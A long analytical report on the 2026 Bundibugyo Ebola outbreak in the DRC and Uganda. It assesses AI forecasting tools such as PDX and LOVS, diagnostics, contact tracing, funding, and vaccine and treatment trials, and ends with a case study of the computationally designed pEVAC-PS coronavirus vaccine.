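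A suitable test already existed. Cepheid (2026), the maker of GeneXpert, describes a cartridge that detects four Ebola species, including Bundibugyo, in about an hour. US regulators had cleared it for the Department of Defense, but it was not part of routine Ebola testing in the DRC. GeneXpert machines work only with Cepheid's own cartridges. MSF Access argues in *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) that countries with such machines depend on one company's decision to supply a given test.

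Manufacturers designed new tests quickly once the species was known. By 8 June more than 90 had told FIND, a diagnostics non-profit, that they had developed or were developing a test for the virus. Most still needed laboratory and clinical evaluation. Around 1 July, according to IPPS's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 45*, responders were using only one molecular test near patients, and it was in very short supply. That test runs on RadiOne, a portable machine from the Korean company KH Medical. The DRC had already installed RadiOne machines to test for mpox.

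RadiOne still needed electricity, protective equipment and trained people. In Mongbwalu, four technicians learned to use it, and WHO Africa reports that such machines reduced the need to send samples to Kinshasa. For any other system, responders would first have had to buy, ship and install the machines. AI could perhaps have produced a 91st test design within hours, but that design would have had to wait in a queue for evaluation.

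### The 80% warning for Uganda

WHO's regional office for Africa had launched an AI system for health emergencies, the Preparedness Data Exchange (PDX), in March. WHO Africa's *From data to decisions* describes a platform that combines risk scores for many hazards with data on climate, laboratories, health workers, clinics and media reports. Officials can query it in ordinary language and get answers with sources. For Ebola, PDX estimates risk from inputs that include the bushmeat trade, deforestation, people's movements and earlier outbreaks, but it cannot diagnose a disease.

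On 15 May, the day the DRC declared the outbreak, PDX estimated an 80% probability of spread to Uganda, according to the WHO Foundation's *Why AI Will Speed up the Next Ebola Response* (2026). The Foundation writes that laboratory tests in Uganda then confirmed two cases and the government postponed the annual Martyrs' Day celebration, which draws many travellers. The Foundation's *Prepare, Predict, Act* goes further and credits the warning with enabling Uganda to find cases, trace contacts and take preventive action.

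The forecast was right, but the virus had reached Uganda at least four days before PDX issued the warning on 15 May. WHO reports that an elderly man from the DRC entered a private hospital in Kampala on 11 May and died on 14 May. The hospital took a sample when it admitted him, and a Ugandan laboratory confirmed the virus on 15 May.

The forecast was also fairly easy to make. Ituri borders Uganda, and traders, miners, patients and displaced people cross between them constantly. Epistorm, an American modelling group, used data on people's movements to rank where the virus was most likely to spread. Uganda's Western Region came second, behind a neighbouring area of the DRC. The first Ugandan patient had sought care in that region before going to Kampala. But Epistorm published the ranking after his case was known, so it shows only that ordinary mobility data support the same forecast.

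One correct forecast is weak evidence that a forecasting system is accurate. If one system always gives a probability of 80% and another always gives 50%, the event happening raises the odds in favour of the first system by a factor of only 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. A proper test of PDX would need many forecasts, including those for places the virus did not reach. South Sudan also borders Ituri and had reported no cases by 13 August, according to SSHAP (2026), a network of social scientists who advise on emergencies. The Foundation gives no PDX probability for South Sudan and no time period for the forecast that the virus would spread to Uganda.

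It's even harder to show that the warning changed what anyone did. The WHO Foundation raises money for WHO and ends both articles with appeals to donors or partners. There seems to be no independent account of the 80% figure or of what Ugandan officials did with it. WHO's first outbreak report lists Uganda's measures, including border screening, quarantine of contacts and teams along pilgrimage routes, without mentioning PDX. In the same report, WHO advises both countries to consider postponing mass gatherings. With one confirmed case on 15 May and another on 16 May, Uganda had reason enough to do all of this.

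Uganda contained its outbreak at 20 confirmed cases and declared it over on 27 August. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) commends the government for controlling transmission quickly. Uganda had prepared long before the warning. It had ended an outbreak of 14 cases in early 2025, when health workers monitored more than 500 contacts, and it rehearsed a full-scale response that July, according to PreventionWeb. It also had a laboratory that could identify the virus, and far fewer infected people to find than the DRC.

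Response teams in Kampala spent a lot of time on paperwork. AFENET's *Facility records review during the 2026 Ebola response active case search* describes them searching hospital registers for patients whom doctors might have missed. Many records had no telephone number or address. Staff could search electronic records within minutes, but these often had the same gaps. Better software could save hours of searching, but it couldn't fill in contact details that were never recorded.

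An earlier warning might have been more useful. If WHO had told Ugandan hospitals on 5 May to watch for very sick patients from Ituri, they would have had six days' notice before the man arrived in Kampala. WHO already had the alert from Mongbwalu, so warning the hospitals then would have required a quick decision more than a better model.

A forecast also does not determine how to respond to the risk. WHO advised countries not to close their borders, because people would then use unmonitored crossings. Enria, Akello and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Border Dynamics Between Uganda and DRC* that closures reduced movement but did not stop it, and pushed people towards more dangerous routes.

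### LOVS and the conflict maps

One person built and maintains the Latent Outbreak Visibility System (LOVS), a smaller project that collects what the health ministry, WHO, UNICEF and aid groups publish about the outbreak. It had gathered over 7,000 pieces of evidence by the time Apolitical, a network for public servants, published a case study of it. Users can ask questions and get answers with references. A map shows the probability that the virus will reach neighbouring health zones, and a statistical section estimates how many cases the official counts miss.

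With up to ten AI coding agents running around the clock, the developer turned a prototype into a working tool in about a week, which might have taken a team of programmers months. The case study also makes several claims about results, which seem to come from the developer's side rather than from an outside evaluation.

The claim that the prototype predicted the outbreak is based on its 20 April forecast of at least one new laboratory-confirmed filovirus spillover in sub-Saharan Africa within six months. The forecast did not specify a country, and such events are common. The region had at least three filovirus outbreaks in 2025: Ebola in Uganda and the DRC, and Marburg virus in Ethiopia. If outbreaks occur at random at a rate of three a year, the chance of at least one in six months is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%. If Mooring and colleagues are right about February, the virus was already spreading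 when the prototype made its forecast.

LOVS publishes dated forecasts and scores them, which PDX is not known to do. On 22 June it forecast more than 1,965 confirmed cases and at least 988 deaths by 19 July. There were 2,423 confirmed cases and 967 deaths, so the case forecast was right and the death forecast was narrowly wrong. The case forecast was easy to meet. The DRC had 363 confirmed cases on 2 June and 689 on 11 June, and a straight line through those two points reaches about 2,065 by 19 July.

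The developer also sent UNICEF a set of recommendations on 12 June. UNICEF's updated response plan, published about six weeks later, had largely the same priorities. Experienced responders would probably have named many of them in June, so the overlap may not mean that AI can do six weeks of planning work in a day. The case study contains no evidence that UNICEF moved staff or supplies any sooner.

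LOVS seems to have identified a real weakness in the handover between the people who trace contacts and the people who treat patients. According to the case study, it did so about a month before the official numbers rose, when the area concerned still had few cases. Fixing the handover would have required vehicles, telephones and staff.

Other responders used AI to compare the locations of cases with those of armed conflict. Richard Hatchett, the head of CEPI, described this work in *How AI is helping fight the latest Ebola outbreak* (Akwagyiram, 2026) and added that "we're kind of learning in real time". A map of both can help a contact tracer avoid a dangerous road. But the people who live along that road still need a visit, so someone has to negotiate safe access or find another way in.

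All of these tools depend on data that arrive late. Stewart's *How We Track an Epidemic in Real Time* explains that days can pass before a rural patient appears in the surveillance system, and by then the patient may have recovered, died or infected others. In mid-June, one modelling group estimated that there were between 3.0 and 10.2 times as many infections as reported cases, according to *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026), a review by the EU's disease control agency, ECDC. More computing can't narrow that range much without more testing.

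### How much depends on isolation

Mooring and colleagues simulated the outbreak from its first infection. In their model, each infected person passes the virus on to a random number of others, on average 2.5 if nobody intervenes. From 24 May, a chosen share of patients go into isolation about two days after their symptoms start and then infect nobody else. The researchers kept only simulations that matched the real outbreak's early deaths, and ran them until 22 August.

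The table assumes that 50 people had died by 24 May. Its last column is 2.51 × (1 − share isolated), which is slightly too low because it ignores the two-day delay.

| Share of patients isolated | Chance of 20,000 or more cases | Chance of 4,000 or more deaths | New infections per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 69% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 17% | 22% | 1.3 |
| 70% | 1% | 3% | 0.8 |
| 95% | 0% | – | 0.1 |

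An outbreak shrinks when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. If each patient initially infects R others on average, responders have to isolate at least 1 − 1/R of patients, which is 60% for R = 2.51. ECDC considers 2.51 rather high because a study of the 2012 Bundibugyo outbreak put R at 1.37, for which isolating 27% would be enough. Estimates of R for the current outbreak range from 1.29 to 3.06, so the required share could be from 22% to 67%.

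The model also suggests how much an earlier warning could help. Nobody knew how many people had died by 24 May, so Mooring and colleagues repeated the simulations with 200 deaths instead of 50. This moved the estimated start of the outbreak from 19 February to 29 January, which is roughly equivalent to starting the response three weeks later. With 70% of patients isolated, the chance of 10,000 or more cases rose from 6% to 42%. The 15 days that responders lost after the first negative tests therefore probably mattered a lot.

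But the gain depends on what responders do with the time. With only 20% of patients isolated, a very large outbreak was likely in both scenarios modelled. The chance of 20,000 or more cases was 65% if 50 people had died by 24 May and 76% if 100 had, which corresponds to starting about 11 days later.

By 21 August the DRC had confirmed 5,458 cases, fewer than in most of the simulations with 20% isolation. The comparison is rough because the model counts every infection, while the official number excludes untested people. The model also omits voluntary precautions such as avoiding the sick.

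### Finding, reaching and isolating patients

CDC lists targets that responders need to meet to end the outbreak. Kabasele and colleagues compared these targets with averages for the three weeks to 21 August, or with the latest figures available.

| What responders have to do | Target | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate alerts within 24 hours | over 90% | 83% |
| Identify contacts of each patient | at least 20 | 10.6 |
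| Follow up the contacts identified | over 95% | 82% |
| Have new patients already on a contact list | over 90% | 15–20% (July) |
| Test people after a validated alert | over 90% | 72% |
| Prevent deaths outside treatment units | 0% | 59% |
| Have a safe-burial team in each affected zone | 100% | 49% |

CDC had no figure for the share of patients isolated promptly, which matters most in its model, but the deaths give a rough indication. If 59% of the people who died of confirmed Ebola died outside a treatment unit, at most 41% were in one when they died, and some of those had probably arrived too late to protect their families.

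Contact tracers must find each contact and check on them for 21 days, the longest usual time between infection and symptoms. In late May they had reached 7% of 1,261 known contacts, according to Daily Sabah's *Ebola response lags weeks behind as thousands remain untraced in DRC* (2026). By 1 July they were following up more than 80% of a much longer list. Progress then stopped, and in the eight weeks to early December the weekly rate stayed between 79% and 84%, below the 95% target.

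The follow-up rate overstates how well tracing works because it leaves out contacts nobody has identified. In August, tracers identified 10.6 contacts per patient and followed up 82% of them, or about 8.7 people. Meeting the targets for both identification and follow-up would mean following up 19 people per patient. In December, Cullinan (2026) reported in *Weaknesses In Ebola Response ‘Unacceptable’ After 200+ Days* that only 11% of new patients had been on a contact list. Even following up everyone on the lists would therefore have caught only about one in nine new patients early.

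WHO blames the shortfall on insecurity, scarce resources, poor mobile networks, displacement, fear, and a lack of transport for supervisors. AI might help a little with some of these, for example by planning routes that let each vehicle reach more villages. But in May the teams also had trouble getting fuel. Crowds attacked hospitals and burned isolation tents to recover the bodies of relatives. Some families hid their sick, and patients who fear the treatment unit have little reason to name 20 friends and relatives to a stranger.

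Fear also helps explain why adding beds is only a partial answer. Many people were dying at home while beds elsewhere stood empty. In August, patients occupied 64% of the country's Ebola beds, below the 80% limit, though some local units were at 140%. Better information could help managers see where to put the next beds, but they would still need to move tents, water, protective suits and nurses there through areas where armed groups operate.

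Supplies moved fastest where WHO had bought them in advance. Its hubs in Nairobi and Dakar sent more than 17 tonnes of protective equipment, tents, medicines and other goods, and the first equipment reached the DRC within 72 hours, according to the WHO Foundation. Test cartridges were still scarce six weeks into the emergency, and the difference is mainly due to what was in stock on 15 May.

### The response plan and the money

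In June, Africa CDC (the African Union's health agency) and WHO published a joint response plan for the continent. WHO Africa's *Continental Preparedness and Response Plan* (2026) put the cost of controlling the outbreak in the affected countries and preparing at least ten others at about $319 million for June to November. "AI analytics and threat assessment" is one of its 14 areas of work.

In mid-July WHO had less than half the money it needed to fight Ebola, according to CNA's *WHO says it has less than half funding needed to fight Ebola* (2026). By November more than $900 million had been paid out, almost three times the June budget, according to Africa CDC figures in a Radio France Internationale report carried in allAfrica's *L'ONG NRC demande «une approche plus globale et inclusive» dans la riposte* (2026). The payments and the budget may not cover the same activities. The planners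 had also set the budget when the DRC and Uganda together had about 129 confirmed cases, and by December the DRC alone had nearly a hundred times as many.

Aid groups in the same report say they had received only a third. MSF complained in November of a lasting gap between the hundreds of millions of dollars raised and what reaches patients, health workers and communities (allAfrica, *MSF alerte sur l'inquiétant décalage entre les moyens financiers déployés*, 2026). A donor can count money as paid once it reaches a government or a UN agency. The recipient may then have to choose local partners and sign contracts, and the partners have to hire people and buy vehicles before anyone visits a patient.

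## Making and testing vaccines in the 2026 Ebola outbreak

When WHO declared the emergency on 17 May, no vaccine made for Bundibugyo virus had been tested in people. The first volunteer received one in Oxford 68 days later. The University of Oxford had developed that vaccine with the Serum Institute of India, a large vaccine manufacturer. Another 129 days passed before it entered a trial in the DRC that can show whether it prevents the disease.

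| Step for the Oxford vaccine | Dates in 2026 | Days | Share of 197 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency declaration to first development contracts | 17 May – 1 June | 15 | 8% |
| Contracts to first dose in a volunteer | 1 June – 24 July | 53 | 27% |
| First dose to recommendation by WHO's advisers | 24 July – 2 November | 101 | 51% |
| Recommendation to first dose in the DRC | 2 – 30 November | 28 | 14% |

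The June and July dates come from IPPS's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* (2026). The November dates come from a WHO release in allAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances* (2026) and from *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) by Epicentre, the research arm of MSF.

### Before the first injection

Little design work remained by 22 May, five days into the emergency. Oxford and Moderna had both built their constructs, the genetic code that each vaccine delivers, according to *Emergency Scientific Consultation on the Bundibugyo Ebola Virus Outbreak* (2026), the report of a meeting that the French infectious-disease research agency ANRS MIE held with WHO and Africa CDC. Moderna's vaccine uses mRNA, as its COVID-19 vaccine did. Oxford's delivers similar instructions in a harmless chimpanzee virus called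 ChAdOx1, which the university also used against COVID-19, as Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* (2026) explains. CEPI and IPPS do not mention any use of AI in their detailed accounts of the vaccine work.

CEPI spent the first two weeks choosing what to fund. It reviewed candidates from around the world, consulted WHO, Africa CDC, Gavi and the affected countries, and announced contracts for three vaccines on 1 June. Before the outbreak, it had also set up six partner networks, covering immunology laboratories, animal testing, epidemiology, manufacturing, clinical research and regulation, and it activated them all within three days of the declaration. CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) gives the Uganda Virus Research Institute as an example of how this preparation helped. The institute already had laboratory tests, reagents and blood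 samples from survivors, which its staff could adapt to the new outbreak. One of its researchers said the team would have been "just observing" without them.

The animal-testing network was less ready. Researchers test whether an Ebola vaccine protects by vaccinating monkeys and then infecting them, which only a few high-containment laboratories can do. CEPI had too little access to these laboratories at first and had to find new partners. The Filovirus CORC (2026), an international research consortium on Ebola and related viruses, noted on 9 June that capacity was very limited worldwide. Its members had to weigh another monkey study of an existing vaccine against studies of the new ones.

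The Serum Institute made the drug substance for the first trials within 14 days of receiving the essential materials. It did this before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. IPPS counts 620,000 doses in stock and 4,000 for use in trials. The factory already had experience with the same vaccine platform, having used it in 2025 to make 400,000 doses of a Rift Valley fever vaccine in 16 days. The 14 days probably exclude creating and testing the master seed, the stock of vaccine virus from which a factory grows its batches. They make up about a quarter of the 53 days between the contract and the first injection. Animal tests, seed preparation and regulatory review took up much of the rest. Oxford opened recruitment on 13 July, while still waiting for regulators, and gave the first injection 11 days later.

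A third vaccine, which the non-profit IAVI was developing, had better results in animals. It used the rVSV platform, which is based on a modified livestock virus. One dose protected every monkey that researchers vaccinated before infection and 83% of those they vaccinated afterwards, though the groups were small. WHO's advisers expected it to be the best single-dose option for people already exposed. But nobody had doses fit for human use, and IPPS's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026) estimated that these would take seven to nine months. CEPI did not announce a manufacturer, Hilleman Laboratories in Singapore, until 30 July.

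Animal tests of a similar vaccine against Marburg virus suggest that Oxford's vaccine may need two doses. That suits health workers, who can have both before they see a patient, but a contact who is already infected may fall ill before the second dose. The first vaccines to reach people were the ones that factories could make soonest, and they may not be the best for stopping an outbreak.

The first injection in 2026 came 80 days after the first report of a case. Lurie and Kelland compare this with the West African epidemic, when the same interval was more than twice as long. Most of the improvement came from recognising the emergency sooner. In the West African epidemic, 138 days passed before WHO declared an emergency. If the whole interval was a little over 160 days, the first volunteers were injected about three or four weeks after the declaration, compared with almost ten weeks in 2026.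 Developers had a head start in 2014, as Lurie and Kelland acknowledge, because they were already working on vaccines against the Zaire species. The 2026 developers started with little more than constructs.

CEPI also says that WHO learned of the first case in under two weeks, compared with three months in West Africa. The two-week figure is measured from the earliest known patient, but if the virus began spreading in February, as the CDC simulations suggest, the delay was about ten weeks.

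### From the first injection to the efficacy trial

Oxford's researchers could not inject all 50 participants in their Phase 1 trial at once. They first gave the vaccine to ten people and reviewed the early safety data before randomly assigning the other 40 to the vaccine or a saline injection. They recorded side effects for 28 days. Moderna's trial followed at three sites in Canada. IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus* (2026) dates its first injections to 4 August, while a photo caption from CEPI (2026) gives 3 August.

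Researchers also had to measure antibodies against a virus for which few laboratories had tests. Survivors' blood is useful for this because it shows how the immune system responds to actual infection. The network had such samples, but sending them across a border requires secure transport and a material transfer agreement, a contract that sets out who may use them and for what. CEPI reports that arranging both caused delays, and says partners should settle them before an outbreak.

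Meanwhile, the efficacy trial had no sponsor, meaning that no organisation had taken legal responsibility for it. WHO had stopped sponsoring the protocol that researchers were adapting, and on 9 June the Filovirus CORC called this a critical issue. The DRC's national biomedical research institute and the University of Antwerp eventually took on the role. At the end of July nobody had committed money for Phase 3 trials, and in late August CEPI still needed $128 million for its vaccine programme. On 13 October the trial was still waiting for ethical and regulatory approval, according to CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026).

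The trial, called Tumaini after the Swahili word for hope, began in Bunia in late October. Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026) dates the first injection to 26 October, although the page is dated 23 October. The first participant received Ervebo, an older vaccine. Oxford's vaccine was added on 30 November, after WHO's advisers had reviewed the animal and Phase 1 data and the DRC's regulator had approved it. The Serum Institute had made the Oxford doses by July, so manufacturing was not holding up the process for most of the 129 days.

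Tumaini uses ring vaccination. When a laboratory confirms a case, the trial team finds the patient's contacts and invites them to join. Contacts are much more likely than other people to fall ill, so researchers need fewer participants and less time than in a trial among the general public. About a decade ago, a trial of this kind in Guinea showed that Ervebo works against the Zaire species. Researchers can also use Tumaini to test several vaccines under one protocol and add new ones as they arrive.

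But the team can only form a ring once someone has found a patient's contacts. On 4 November, nine days after the trial started, the team had four rings in place and was preparing several more. The DRC was confirming roughly 70 cases a day, so the team could have formed rings around more than 600 patients in those nine days. New trials usually start slowly, and the pace may have picked up since. Still, Lurie and Kelland wrote in August that contact tracing and other fieldwork were too weak to support an effective vaccine rollout, and the trial relies on the same fieldwork. WHO expects the first vaccine results in early 2027.

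Moderna's vaccine became the third in the trial on 7 December, according to Epicentre's *Ebola in DRC* (2026). A second Phase 1 trial of the vaccine started in Uganda on 27 November, with about 224 volunteers aged one to 65, according to Xinhua's *Uganda launches Africa's 1st trial of mRNA vaccine against Bundibugyo Ebola* (2026). The earlier trials in Oxford and Canada admitted only adults.

### Ervebo, a vaccine for a different species

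Ervebo was the only vaccine that needed no development. It is licensed against the Zaire species and has a good safety record, and the global emergency stockpile held 440,000 doses in August, according to Gavi's *The Ebola situation is grave; we must use every tool we have*. But it was unclear whether Ervebo would work against Bundibugyo virus, whose genome differs from that of the other Ebola species by more than 30%.

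In May there was little evidence that Ervebo protected against Bundibugyo virus. Researchers had once given the vaccine to four monkeys and then infected them with the virus. Three survived, compared with one of four unvaccinated monkeys, but the vaccinated animals still had symptoms and virus in their blood. If the vaccine had no effect and four of the eight monkeys were going to survive anyway, at least three of the survivors would be in the vaccinated group 24% of the time by chance (17 of 70 possible arrangements). Vaccinated people had antibodies that recognised Bundibugyo virus, but at levels at least ten times lower than those against the Zaire species.

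WHO therefore advised against using Ervebo outside research. In its guidance of 28 May, it also considered how using the vaccine would affect public confidence (WHO, 2026). People who fell ill after an injection might reasonably have refused the next vaccine, and health workers who wrongly believed they were safe might have taken more risks. The argument for using Ervebo was that it was available immediately and might have saved some lives in an outbreak that was killing about half of confirmed patients.

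The advisers changed their position on 31 July, after new results from monkeys, ferrets, and laboratory tests with harmless viruses that carry the Bundibugyo surface protein. WHO (2026) reports that they recommended moving Ervebo straight into a Phase 3 trial because no vaccine made for the virus was ready. The DRC asked for doses, and on 17 August the stockpile's managers released 70,000, with 20,000 set aside for the trial and 50,000 for frontline and health workers. Gavi paid $7 million, or $100 a dose.

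Health workers began receiving the vaccine on 27 August, according to Reuters' *Congo starts Ebola vaccinations for health workers* (2026). The first dose of this finished, stockpiled vaccine was thus given ten days after the decision. The trial doses took far longer. The advisers' recommendation came 75 days after the emergency declaration, and Tumaini started 87 days after that.

The health workers get Ervebo under compassionate use, which allows doctors to give a product for a disease it isn't licensed to treat or prevent. Researchers are collecting data on these workers, but without a randomly chosen comparison group it will be hard to separate the vaccine's effect from differences in exposure or protective equipment. On 31 August WHO (2026) still found the evidence insufficient and called for a randomised ring trial.

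People vaccinated in earlier outbreaks may have offered a quicker source of evidence. More than 300,000 people in the affected regions had received Ervebo, and in June the Filovirus CORC urged researchers to check whether they were catching the disease less often. Such a study needs no monkeys or new injections, but it does need reliable vaccination records for both patients and comparable healthy people. Some of the injections were also more than five years old, so a weak result could have meant only that protection had faded.

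### A treatment trial prepared two years earlier

PARTNERS, the main treatment trial, enrolled its first patient in Bunia on 2 July, 46 days after the emergency declaration. Its organisers had finished the core protocol at a workshop in Kampala in February 2024 so they could use it in the next outbreak of Ebola or a related virus. They first used it that September, when Marburg virus broke out in Rwanda, and were enrolling patients within three weeks. In 2026 they only had to write annexes for the DRC, Uganda and Bundibugyo virus, get them approved and wait for treatment units to open.

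The trial tests two existing drugs, MBP134 and remdesivir. MBP134 is a mixture of two antibodies that protected monkeys even when researchers gave it seven days after infection, and remdesivir is an antiviral. Patients are randomly assigned to each drug separately, so a quarter get both, a quarter get neither, and the rest get one or the other. All receive standard supportive care. With 1,000 participants, the upper end of the target, researchers can compare the 500 patients who got MBP134 with the 500 who did not, then make the same comparison for remdesivir. If half of patients die without a drug, a trial of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting the benefit of a drug that lowers the share to 41%. Each participant's result is known after 28 days.

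The PARTNERS trial enrolled its 200th patient about 14 weeks after the DRC declared the outbreak, which IPPS calls a record pace for a randomised trial of Ebola treatments. Enrolment averaged about four patients a day from 2 July. The DRC confirmed some 4,000 cases over roughly the same weeks, so the trial enrolled about one patient in 20. Only patients in participating treatment units can join, and there were two such units at the end of July. At four patients a day, the trial would reach its minimum of 700 around the end of December.

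A companion trial is testing obeldesivir tablets in people who have had risky contact with a patient. The body converts obeldesivir into the same active substance as remdesivir. The trial enrolled its first participant on 16 July, also using a protocol that researchers had prepared in advance. The tablets could protect people during about the first ten days after vaccination, before Ervebo produces antibodies. At the May meeting, Armand Sprecher of MSF argued that the tablets would also help contact tracers, who would at last have something to offer the people they visit.

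### How much sooner AI could have brought the vaccines

The estimates below are judgements about what good AI tools could have saved for the Oxford vaccine if people had used them from the first day. No study has measured these savings.

| Step | Actual days | Work that AI could have speeded up | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration to contracts | 15 | Comparing candidates, drafting contracts | 2–5 days |
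| Contracts to first dose | 53 | Preparing trial documents and safety data | 2–7 days |
| First dose to recommendation | 101 | Drafting transfer agreements and the efficacy protocol, analysing results | 7–21 days |
| Recommendation to first dose in the DRC | 28 | Preparing and checking the regulatory file | 2–7 days |
| Total | 197 | | 13–40 days |

The time savings are modest because so much of the time was spent on work AI could not shorten. The speed of the laboratory work depended on cells and animals, and the Phase 1 volunteers needed weeks of follow-up. A program could have drafted a transfer agreement in minutes, but institutions in two countries still had to accept its terms. It could have warned in May that the efficacy trial would need a sponsor, but researchers knew that by early June and still had to find one. Some drafting was already fast, and AI could have saved at most two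 days on one treatment protocol. Mosoka Fallah of Africa CDC said at the May meeting that scientists had produced it within 24 to 48 hours by building on existing protocols.

Producing the vaccine faster could have saved at most about 35 days by itself, because Oxford's vaccine could not have joined the Tumaini trial before the trial opened on day 162. To save more time, AI would also have had to speed up the trial's preparation.

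Earlier preparation could have saved much more time. If Oxford's vaccine had already been through Phase 1, with doses in storage and an approved sponsor and core protocol for the efficacy trial, the trial might have started in the DRC about as quickly as PARTNERS did, which would have been about 150 days sooner. AI could contribute to such preparation between outbreaks, but someone would have to pay for trials and doses against a virus that had caused only two known outbreaks before 2026.

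AI might also help by predicting which existing products work against a new virus. A program can compare the virus's proteins with those of its relatives and estimate whether an antibody will still bind. By early June 2026, six rapid Ebola tests, which use antibodies to detect viral proteins, were on the market and five more were in late development. Their manufacturers said all of them could detect Bundibugyo virus, but some based this claim on this kind of computer analysis alone. Africa CDC's advisers recommended none of the tests, and the agency planned to evaluate the promising ones in the laboratory.

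The antibody drug maftivimab is further along. It attaches to a part of the virus's surface protein that differs little between Ebola species, and in cell cultures it blocks Bundibugyo virus about as well as it blocks the Zaire species. In June there were no published results from infected monkeys. In November WHO announced that maftivimab would soon join PARTNERS, which can test whether the drug saves patients.

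A good prediction could help researchers decide which products to test first in the few monkeys available. It would not have settled the argument over Ervebo. Laboratories had already shown that people vaccinated with Ervebo have antibodies that bind to Bundibugyo virus, but the Filovirus CORC noted that researchers had not established how many of these antibodies a person needs to be protected.

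## An AI-designed vaccine and AI-drafted trial documents

The Ebola outbreak offers little evidence of what AI can do for vaccine developers. Elsewhere, researchers have used AI to design a coronavirus vaccine, draft trial documents and look for signs of immunity in the blood. The coronavirus vaccine, pEVAC-PS, has reached human trials, and its dates show how long testing took after it was designed.

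### Designing pEVAC-PS

The University of Cambridge and DIOSynVax, Jonathan Heeney's company, developed the vaccine pEVAC-PS to protect against sarbecoviruses, a group that includes the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19 and many bat viruses. Most vaccines use an antigen copied from one strain, but pEVAC-PS carries the genetic code for an artificial antigen that resembles the whole group.

*A computationally designed antigen eliciting broad humoral responses against SARS-CoV-2* (Vishwanath, Carnell and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team made the antigen. In June 2020 they downloaded the spike protein sequences of all known sarbecoviruses and kept the receptor-binding domain, the part that many of these viruses use to attach to cells. One program arranged the sequences in a family tree, and another calculated an artificial sequence as close as possible to every virus in the tree.

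The researchers then altered this core sequence, using what laboratories knew about three antibodies. Two attach to sites that are nearly the same across the group, and the third attaches to a site that varies a lot. In some designs, the researchers added a spot where the body's cells would attach a sugar molecule. The sugar hides the variable site, so the immune system should concentrate on the shared ones. Software estimated where the change would disturb the protein's structure least.

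The researchers tested eight designs in mice. The core sequence on its own did no better than the matching part of the COVID-19 virus. The most successful design had a sugar over the variable site, and the antibodies it triggered bound best or second best to each of four spike proteins. In guinea pigs, it triggered more neutralising antibodies (those that stop a virus from entering cells) against SARS and two bat viruses than an almost natural COVID-19 antigen did.

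Whether this counts as AI depends partly on the definition. In their 2023 paper, the researchers call the method computational and name programs that build family trees and model proteins. In its June 2026 announcement, the University of Cambridge credits machine learning and calls pEVAC-PS the first vaccine with an active component that came entirely from computer simulations to be tested in humans. "Entirely" is a slight overstatement, since the researchers relied on laboratory studies of antibodies and needed tests in mice to choose among the designs.

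### Six years from design to publication

The trial dates below come from the entry *Phase I vaccine study of pEVAC-PS coronavirus vaccine* in ISRCTN, a public registry, and the publication date comes from the university.

| Step | Dates | Months | Share of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs to first volunteer | June 2020 – December 2021 | 18 | 25% |
| First volunteer to end of recruitment | December 2021 – September 2023 | 21 | 29% |
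| End of recruitment to publication | September 2023 – June 2026 | 33 | 46% |

The researchers downloaded the sequences and finished the designs in the same month, so designing them instantly would have brought the results forward by a month at most.

Choosing among the designs took at least 44 days, because the mice needed two injections 30 days apart and another two weeks to produce antibodies. A manufacturer then had to make a batch fit for human use, which the researchers tested in rabbits over about eight weeks. An ethics committee approved the trial on 29 September 2021. The first volunteer was due to receive the vaccine 76 days later, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge coronavirus vaccine enters clinical trial* (2021). Moderna took only 65 days to go from genome to first dose, but it had a well-tested platform and far more money. It is unclear how much of the 18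 months the Cambridge team spent waiting for funds or factory time.

The team finished recruiting 16 months after its target of May 2022. The original protocol included some waiting, because researchers would check the first group's antibodies four weeks after the second dose, or eight weeks after the first, before choosing the next doses. The team had planned to admit only people with no sign of past infection, just as the Omicron variant began to spread. It later accepted people who had gone 180 days without an infection, which suggests that suitable volunteers had become hard to find.

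The trial ran for another year after recruitment ended, since researchers could follow volunteers for up to 12 months. Publication came 21 months after that, a period presumably spent on analysis, writing and peer review. Today's AI could probably have shortened that period more than any other. But faster publication brings a vaccine sooner only if somebody is ready to run the next trial, and in June 2026 the larger Phase 2 trial had not yet begun.

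### What 39 volunteers could show

The volunteers were healthy adults aged 18 to 50 with two or three previous COVID-19 vaccinations. Each received two doses of pEVAC-PS four weeks apart, at one of four dose levels from 0.2 to 1.2 milligrams. A needle-free device pushed the DNA vaccine into the skin in a fine jet of liquid.

Nobody had a serious reaction, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Universal coronavirus vaccine clears first human safety trial*. One volunteer had seven severe symptoms, which the researchers attributed to a COVID-19 infection that happened to follow the injection. A trial this small can detect only common problems. If a serious side effect affected 7.4% of people, there would be a 5% chance that none of the 39 volunteers would have it (0.926^39 ≈ 0.05).

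The immune responses were modest, and higher doses did not consistently produce more antibodies. The researchers tested for neutralising antibodies only in the two highest-dose groups. These antibodies rose against an Omicron variant in one group and against Delta in the other, but did not rise against the SARS virus in either. Because the researchers compared several viruses and time points, one or two such rises could be due to chance.

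Blood from six volunteers also contained antibodies against regions that the viruses share, as the designers had intended. Foster explains in *Preventing the next pandemic using AI-designed vaccines* that such antibodies may protect people by recruiting other parts of the immune system, even if they show little effect in a neutralisation test.

The trial could not show how much of any immune response came from the vaccine, because it had no comparison group and its volunteers already had antibodies from earlier vaccinations. It also ran through successive waves of COVID-19, so many volunteers were exposed to the virus during the study (Lutton, 2026, *Researchers test single vaccine built to prevent future coronavirus pandemics*). The trial was also not meant to show whether the vaccine prevents disease.

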